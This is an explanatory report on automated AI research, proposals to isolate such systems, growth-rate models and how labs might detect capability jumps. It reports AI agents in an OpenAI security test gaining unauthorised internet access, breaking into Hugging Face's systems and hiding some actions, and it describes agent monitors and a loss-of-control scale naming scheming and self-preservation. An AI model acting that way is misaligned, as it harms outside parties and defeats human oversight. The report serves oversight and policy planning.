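# Isolating Automated AI Research Systems and Planning for Sudden Capability Jumps

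## What automated AI research is and why isolation and emergency plans are proposed

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop new AI systems by writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. The companies that train the most capable models (the labs, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) have given a growing share of this work to their own models since 2025. Some researchers expect this to compress years of progress into months, and they have proposed two precautions. Isolation puts technical and physical limits on what can pass between an AI system and the outside world. An emergency response plan specifies who does what if AI capabilities suddenly rise or people lose control of the systems.

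Both proposals depend on how AI models are trained and run. A model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, which a lab finds through training. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the model data or tasks, measures how far the output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly. This sometimes takes three months or more. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference. Training and inference both take place on computing clusters, which are large collections of specialised chips joined by fast networks.

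A finished model is a file, so a lab can add another AI researcher by starting another copy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much research work one company could produce this way. OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, the hardware could produce about 20 million researcher-days of work every day, give or take a factor of ten. The estimate assumes expert-level systems that cost no more to run than today's, and such systems do not exist yet.

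CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that labs usually use a new model in their own research before they sell it. Because of this practice, called internal deployment, the most capable research systems may be ones the public has never seen.

### An agent's working day

An AI agent is a model running in a loop with tools. It can open files, write code, start a program, read the output and choose its next action. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes an example. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave an agent running Claude, Anthropic's model, a little text about the fault and access to the cluster. The agent worked through the running jobs, changed one setting at a time, found the debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours; Anthropic would normally expect it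 to take two or three days.

Experiments follow the same loop. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of checks. The agent rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These figures depend heavily on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training.

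Choosing what to try next is harder, and the evidence is more mixed. In one project, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

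In a second test, Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so the models' advice seems most useful when a researcher has already gone wrong.

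When a better model finishes training, the lab can put it into these same jobs almost at once, where its extra skill helps build its successor. A better chip also helps engineers design the next one, but companies must first manufacture it and build a data centre around it, which takes years. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because of this difference. How much the software loop can accelerate progress is disputed.

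### How far automation has gone

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures lines of code, not their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, which the company suspects is also too high. Human review of the new code has become a bottleneck.

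Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, used a different measure. It sorted the company's research work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. Claude had reached AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", for 26% of the work by August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL3, AI does large portions of the work under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at that level or higher, and none was at AL5.

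"Leads" here refers to AL4, the level at which the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, which is a good deal less than running a research programme. The index also has weak foundations. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records, that no standard method exists, and that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to rate AI-generated work.

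The same publication reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and sent about 50 cases a week to human reviewers. Staff also supervise agents in other ways, but the monitoring sends very little of the agents' activity to a person.

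OpenAI and Google have published less information that can be compared. OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, describes systems that routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days, according to a summary by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) published through GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Google says it uses AI in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task", but this statement does not measure how much it uses AI.

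None of these figures measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. The evidence on that changed within weeks. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. On 5 November, the nonprofit evaluator METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October, the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty.

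The two findings are closer than they look. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for four-fifths of the increase, then AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and METR's range extends well above and below that figure. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic also told METR that research still advances mainly with AI as an assistant, not through fully autonomous contributions.

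Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a road map. The case for isolation rests partly on the same worry that research results are valuable to whoever obtains them.

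### Where the two proposals come from

Calls for human control of this loop predate the current figures. In March 2024, an international group of scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a red line that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The proposal leaves open how to enforce this against a system that can act on its own. Other 2024 work on emergency preparedness covered whether the US federal government could detect an AI-related threat to national security and respond in time.

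Chan and colleagues brought the two concerns together in a September 2026 paper. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and three of the best-known researchers in the field, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. The paper therefore doesn't commit their employers to anything, but it does show that people who run this research consider the danger serious.

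The paper proposes that policymakers consider requiring "certain evaluations or deployments" of automated AI research systems to take place in suitably isolated environments, such as an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Isolation would help prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights or sensitive research results out of the place where the lab keeps them. It would also contain AI systems that try to escape human control. The GovAI summary describes the proposal more broadly, as requiring AI research itself to take place in isolated environments. The difference matters a great deal for cost, since a lab could isolate a few dangerous tests far more easily than the daily work of 30,000 agents.

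The emergency plans appear in a different part of the paper, on how society might adapt. Chan and colleagues ask governments to create and maintain plans for several scenarios of extreme AI progress, including severe disruption of the labour market, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI systems. They argue that ordinary policymaking would be too slow once progress had accelerated, so governments would have to prepare beforehand and act on those preparations as evidence came in. They also suggest that governments work out incident procedures with data-centre operators and labs, including ways to pause particular AI research workloads.

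Many experts doubt that such an acceleration will come. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Many named automated AI research as one of the field's most urgent risks, but they disagreed about whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. CSET finds no consensus on whether progress will speed up or level off. It adds that new data may not settle the matter in advance, because the two camps hold different assumptions about how AI research works. Chan and colleagues themselves list shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs among the things that could stop the acceleration.

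The paper's argument for preparing holds even if much of this doubt is justified, because it requires only that the acceleration be reasonably possible and that the preparations take longer to make than the event would allow. The stronger objection is that the precautions would do harm if nothing happened. The paper concedes that delayed progress is a loss, and that a badly drafted power to slow research could let a government hold back every lab except a favoured one.

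### Three events that call for different responses

"Emergency" can refer to quite different situations here, and a plan that fits one of them may be useless in another.

In a capability jump, what AI systems can do rises much further or faster than recent trends predicted. This can happen without any failure. For example, a model might finish training and score far above expectations while every agent stays within its limits and no weights leave the lab. The lab must then decide whether to give the new model to its research agents, under what isolation, and whom to tell first. Carrying on as usual is dangerous because each day of internal deployment may bring the next model closer. METR's finding of a doubled pace is a mild example, and it became public through an invited review rather than an accident.

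A control incident is a breach in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and exceed the limits set for them, whether or not their capabilities have surprised anyone. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a security test gained unauthorised access to the internet, and some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After such a breach, staff first have to stop the agents and cut their connections. They then have to find out what the agents reached and whether anything, especially a copy of the weights, is still running elsewhere. A lab that mistook a control incident for a capability jump might spend its first hours on evaluations and meetings while the agents kept working.

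Large-scale harm outside the lab may occur without a capability jump or a breach. A criminal group could use a model that has been on sale for months to attack a power grid or help make a pathogen. The people able to limit the damage would then mostly be grid operators, hospitals and public health agencies. Switching off the lab's cluster may achieve little, particularly if the attackers have their own copy of the weights. Isolation can make theft of the weights less likely, but the response to an attack involves treating patients and restoring electricity, so most of it falls to governments.

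## How fast progress could accelerate and how much time that leaves

The time available to respond to such events depends on how fast AI systems are improving at the time. Most attempts to estimate this use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to a lab in which AI does all the research with a fixed stock of computing hardware.

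### The feedback loop as an equation

Let A stand for the quality of a lab's software (its algorithms, data and code) and E for the amount of research labour working on it. The speed at which A rises is then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. At a λ of 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. At a lower value, they make less than twice the progress because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. In fields such as chip design, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers.

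Once AI research is fully automated, better software lets the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, or more capable ones, so E rises in proportion to A. (Chan and colleagues assume this proportionality for more capable researchers but call the assumption questionable.) Substituting this proportionality into the equation gives dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β+1), where c is a constant. The percentage growth rate of A is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1.

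The table shows how long successive doublings of software quality would take. These times are illustrative calculations, not forecasts. Each row starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent rate from software improvements alone, and keeps β at 1.01, so only λ differs between rows.

| Returns to research effort | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 9th doubling | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
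| r = 0.61 | 4.5 months | 13 months | 39 months | 12.5 years |
| r = 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| r = 1.39 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 16 days | 17 months |

The bottom row is the case that Chan and colleagues calculate. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so after nine doublings progress is slightly more than ten times as fast as at the start. From this they estimate that the pace could rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. The estimate holds only if r stays at this level and nothing else slows progress. The 1.5 years also start at full automation, and none of Anthropic's research has reached that level yet, according to its own index.

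If the bottom row continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, so software quality in the model would become infinite two months after the pace had risen tenfold. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually fall below 1, which would prevent this, because computation has physical limits. They don't know how much improvement is possible before then. After nine doublings, software would already be 512 times better than at the start, running on the same chips.

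### What the estimates of r rest on

The estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Using historical data from computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, they found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field, and output by training efficiency, meaning how much less computing a given result required over time.

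The 90% intervals for the three fields are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so the data for the first two are compatible with progress that fades. Ho and Whitfill themselves think the whole debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

Estimates of r could be too high or too low. Labs were buying computing hardware very quickly during the years the data cover, and some gains credited to software may have depended on it. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If software gains did depend on growing hardware, r would be lower than the historical figure when hardware is fixed. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and they treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones.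 If a brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, r may be higher.

The 17-month estimate is even less certain, because it depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, the average across the three fields, so doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by about 2.6. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Recalculating with λ set to 1 and r unchanged gives about 23 months for the tenfold rise. That is still quick, but the six-month difference comes from changing a parameter that the data barely constrain.

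### Computing power for experiments

The equation leaves out hardware, which researchers need to test their ideas. If labour can replace hardware, a lab with abundant AI labour can run fewer, better-designed experiments. Otherwise, millions of AI researchers would be waiting for the same chips. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, labour and hardware can largely replace each other. Below 1, each is of limited use without the other, and at 0 extra labour achieves nothing unless hardware grows too.

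Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate depends on how far the labs shifted towards computing as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Measured in raw computing power, they shifted a lot, and σ was 2.58. But the largest models were growing, so an experiment close to full scale was becoming more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many such experiments a lab could afford, σ was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

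On the second estimate, a software-driven intelligence explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers could have set one off without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

I wouldn't put much weight on either number.

The study has only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, and it assumes that every firm always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That ratio comes from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that is closer to the reverse, with about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed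 constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed much over time, their second estimate could be badly wrong.

The underlying disagreement is about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) points to a history of algorithmic improvements reducing the compute needed for experiments and training runs. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, such improvements don't help because they also make the largest models more powerful, so a test near full scale still takes the same share of the lab's chips. Labs can already predict some results from very small training runs. If AI systems made such predictions steadily more reliable, hardware would limit progress less.

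A hardware limit can also slow an acceleration without preventing it. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, one standard formula with a σ of about 0.83 caps the speed-up in software progress from unlimited AI researchers at roughly 30 times, which leaves room for a tenfold rise. But at a σ of 0.5, with labour and hardware given equal weight, the cap is only twofold (arithmetic).

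### Data, stubborn tasks and training time

A shortage of data would probably affect some abilities much more than others. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the results quickly. Much of AI research works the same way, since an agent can change training code and see whether the model trains faster. In biology, feedback comes from experiments that are slower, noisier and more expensive.

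Cunningham and colleagues therefore think faster progress in easily checked work is more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. A lab's models could improve sharply in software and mathematics while their performance in laboratory biology hardly changed. Emergency planners can't assume that every danger would arrive at once, or that a model with modest biology scores is behind in everything else.

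Tasks that AI cannot do may end an acceleration soon after it begins. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which stalls until AI can improve the other process too. In theory, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks, but Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will matter.

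Training runs add another kind of delay. In the equation, each improvement takes effect immediately, but a lab may have to wait three months or more for a new model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) is about this delay, which it calls the generation time, meaning the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of improvements fit into any period, so progress can't reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Ord finds it plausible that progress would climb from its present exponential rate to a much faster one, stay there for a while and then level off.

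The 17-month calculation seems less plausible given how long training takes. Fewer than six three-month training runs fit into 17 months, and the last would have to deliver nearly four doublings of software quality (arithmetic). Labs could avoid some of the wait for new training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how far either method can go. Ord doesn't conclude that a slower explosion would be safe. A steady tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade of human-paced progress every year.

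### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the loop in today's labs, where people still do part of the research. They asked whether better models raise research productivity enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or hardware. They calculate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability tests into one score, to make research at least 15% more productive.

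The current figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9% a point, compounded over those 16 points, or less if they overstated it.

This puts the loop below the threshold, but the result depends partly on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list is ten times a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already exceed it (this is arithmetic on their numbers, not their finding). They also believe that the gain per point has been rising, which an average over 16 points would hide. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents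 had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing that fast, labs may be getting less progress from each unit of it than was assumed in the calculation.

Forecasts leave it uncertain how fast AI progress could accelerate. In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predictions) 8%, that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. These are predictions of different events, and a system could build its own successor without setting off explosive progress.

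### What a delay costs

Some legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents are 72 hours or 15 days. If a lab reached ten times today's pace, it would make 30 days' worth of today's progress in 72 hours and 150 days' worth in 15 days. A year's worth would take about five weeks. At twice today's pace, the lab would make 6 days' worth of today's progress in 72 hours and 30 days' worth in 15 days.

Software quality doubles every 4.5 months at today's pace, so 150 days of progress at that pace is slightly more than one doubling. If a lab made that much progress in 15 days, a government that heard about the event 15 days late would be dealing with an automated workforce about twice as large, or twice as productive, as when the event began.

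These conversions apply to software progress only. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to additional computing. On that split, a tenfold software pace with fixed hardware is about five times the recent overall pace, so a 72-hour delay loses about 15 days of progress at the recent overall pace. The arithmetic also assumes a constant pace during the delay. If r were still above 1, the pace would be rising, and the delay would lose somewhat more progress.

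Preparations that involve construction or legislation have to come first. A lab that waited for full automation before planning an isolated data centre could pass the tenfold mark before the data centre opened, and legal powers can also take years to establish. Defences that AI can't speed up much also have to come first. AI might help to design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

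Other preparations take little effort and could be ready within weeks, such as deciding who may stop a training run, giving that person a tested way to do it, and agreeing which measurements would justify it. They still have to be in place before progress accelerates, because at ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much in three weeks spent settling them as it now does in seven months. Judgements about a particular model can reasonably wait, since nobody can know in advance which abilities will have jumped.

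## Detecting a capability jump and deciding when to act

Most of the evidence of a capability jump is inside the labs. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale and compare its scores with those of earlier models, but a change in trend shows up only after several more models have come out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. That finding draws on scores up to at least November 2025, 19 months after the change.

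### What labs and outsiders can measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that labs, governments or independent researchers could collect. Scores on research tests, such as reproducing a published result or picking the more promising of two ideas, are among the easiest to collect, and labs already publish many of them. They show what a model can do on well-defined tasks, which may be a poor guide to how much research it does in practice.

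To find out how much research AI does, a lab can ask its staff, track their time or rate the work. Time-tracking software would show whether researchers were spending less time writing code and more time directing agents and checking their output. Staff may object to the surveillance, and the hours recorded don't measure how much mental effort the checking takes.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic rated how automated its own research work was, using about 15,000 tasks drawn from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted into a tree of 542 categories. Claude examined how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude then assigned an automation level. The 26% in the article's title is the share of internal AI research and development that Claude leads, and it is based on the level called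 AL4. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person who approves work at AL4 doesn't have to understand it.

OpenAI publishes different measures from Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues list staff productivity, experiment speed, and how much researchers use coding agents for different tasks. OpenAI also groups agents' tasks by estimated length and records how often agents succeed and how often people have to step in. Nobody can convert these figures into a share of research comparable with Anthropic's, so the same jump might show up differently at the two labs.

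A lab can track algorithmic progress more directly by measuring how much less computing it needs each year to reach the same test score. If it needs half as much as last year, efficiency has doubled. The lab may have to train extra models that it never intends to use to get an accurate figure. The cause of the improvement can also be unclear, because the same algorithm can look better in a bigger training run. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

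As AI takes over research, a lab would probably also spend a larger share of its budget on computing and a smaller share on salaries, and more of the computing would go to running agents. Outsiders can estimate some of this from public sources. They can also count researchers, but a lab may keep hiring as automation advances, because people become more valuable until AI can do the whole job. Chan and colleagues want governments to learn how labs divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, partly because this would improve the weak estimates of r. Mint reports that Anthropic has published a different split, in which safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July and about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research.

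AI's part in high-stakes decisions is harder to measure. A lab could attach a questionnaire to the approvals it already requires for a large training run or a release. Staff would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation they adopted almost unchanged. They would also record how they had overseen it. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations, so the lab could check their answers against a list of the actions that agents may take without human approval.

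Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider information about these decisions highly sensitive and suggest that labs report it to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Such totals would protect trade secrets but could hide a jump at a single lab.

### The thresholds in the labs' safety frameworks

A measurement becomes a trigger only when someone attaches an action to a particular value. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done this for the figures above. The labs' safety frameworks, which commit them to precautions as models improve, do include thresholds for AI research, but these thresholds mostly describe what a model could replace or how much it could speed up research.

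| Framework | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025: High | As useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, same framework: Critical | Fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent, or by a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
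| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025: acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Stronger security for the weights, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, same framework: automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | A higher level of security still, and a safety case |

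OpenAI's Critical threshold includes an early sign and a late one. The early sign, a superhuman agent, could in principle trigger the threshold before progress accelerated. The late sign is a fivefold speed-up that must last for several months. In three months at that pace, OpenAI would make 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach, so these definitions may change.

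Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The relevant threshold is "dramatic acceleration", and in its system cards Anthropic has considered whether AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. The company's obligations on crossing the threshold are less definite than they once were. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On 5 November, co-founder Sam McCandlish said Anthropic would report within weeks on where it stands against the policy, according to ETV Bharat.

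Anthropic's February risk report shows how much judgement goes into deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Its models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and to Anthropic's failure to consider that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate the whole process.

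Even a reliable survey would not settle how large a productivity gain is needed to double overall progress. Progress also depends on computing power, so it rises by less than staff productivity. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. METR (2026) guessed in a July note that a gain of about 3.5 times would be enough, and that researchers might reach it within a year or so. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around five times. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported were real, it would be enough to double progress by METR's guess, nearly enough by Redwood's figure, and far from enough by Anthropic's own estimate.

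### A warning scale for loss of control

A model may also start to escape control without any jump in capability. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a warning scale for this, adapted from how intelligence agencies watch for threats. Analysts list the signs they expect in advance, then record which ones have appeared. The paper lists seven for AI: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour.

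- **Level 0:** normal operation, with none of the signs.
- **Level 1:** signs only in research or controlled tests.
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign.
- **Level 3:** several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across different settings.
- **Level 4:** widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm.
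- **Level 5:** a fundamental failure of control, in which corrections don't work and the harm is large and hard to contain.

The Hugging Face breach is difficult to place on this scale. It began in a security test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents broke into a real company's systems and tried to hide some of what they had done, which suggests Level 4. People could spend the first day of an emergency disagreeing about which level applies.

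The scale would also not detect a capability jump in a well-behaved model. A lab could train a system far better at research than anyone had forecast and remain at Level 0. A lab therefore needs separate triggers for capability and behaviour. The institute left specific measures for reducing the risk to later publications.

### How a trigger can come too late

Anthropic's index shows how much can change between reports. Mint and IT之家 both date its starting value, under 1%, to February 2026, while Chan and colleagues give 1% for March. The table starts at 1% in February and reaches 26% in August. The values in between are calculated, not Anthropic's figures, and assume that the share grew each month either by the same factor or by the same number of percentage points.

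| Reporting schedule | Same factor each month | Same number of points each month | First report above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, every February | 1% | 1% | February 2027 at the earliest |
| Quarterly, from February | 1%, 5%, 26% | 1%, 14%, 26% | August or May |
| Monthly, from February | 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 9%, 15%, 26% | 1%, 5%, 9%, 14%, 18%, 22%, 26% | July or May |

Suppose a government had planned to send in inspectors when the share reached 10%. With annual reports, it would not have known for at least half a year after the share passed that level. Quarterly reports might have worked, but if growth was exponential, they would have shown 5% in May and 26% in August. Monthly reports would have given the government one more month if growth was exponential, and no advantage over quarterly reports otherwise.

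Preparing the figures also takes time. Anthropic published the August value on 17 September. It built the task list from July's records, so it probably calculated the February value afterwards. A government that had demanded this measure in February would not have received a figure then.

A careful investigation can take longer than a reporting interval. METR's investigation at Anthropic took about 11 weeks. At ten times today's pace, a lab would make as much progress in that time as it now makes in about two years. Such investigations are useful now, while the acceleration is modest, but a first response would later have to rely on something quicker.

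Some tests become unreliable just when they are most needed. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR set the scale by timing programmers it hired, who took about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A trigger set at 40 hours, roughly a working week, could therefore fail to go off even if a model far exceeded it.

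METR can add longer tasks, but someone has to write them and pay people to attempt them. Meanwhile, a lab can look for other evidence, such as agents finishing projects that its staff had expected to take weeks.

### How a trigger can misfire

On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive tasks that people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, attributed the difference to the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages what it can remember. The foundation's standard harness produced the lower score, and a harness with memory-management features designed by OpenAI produced the higher one.

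A trigger set at 90% would have gone off at the 99.9% score from one harness but not at the 62.7% score from the standard harness. Comparing the 99.9% with an earlier model's result on the standard harness would also have made the jump look much larger than it was. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models.

The higher score still matters for safety because OpenAI's research agents can use OpenAI's own tools, and a test without those tools may understate what the agents can do inside the company. A lab needs results from an unchanged harness to see whether progress has accelerated, and results from its best harness to judge how dangerous a model might be. If a framework sets a percentage threshold without naming the harness, the lab can influence whether a model reaches it by choosing which harness to use.

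Code output can mislead in a similar way, because it could rise sharply while research barely speeds up. METR's July note suggests that AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. AI may also speed people up more than 20 times on minor programs they would not otherwise have written, which are worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

METR's finding that the pace doubled also has weaknesses. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, not to messier work. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. But METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation.

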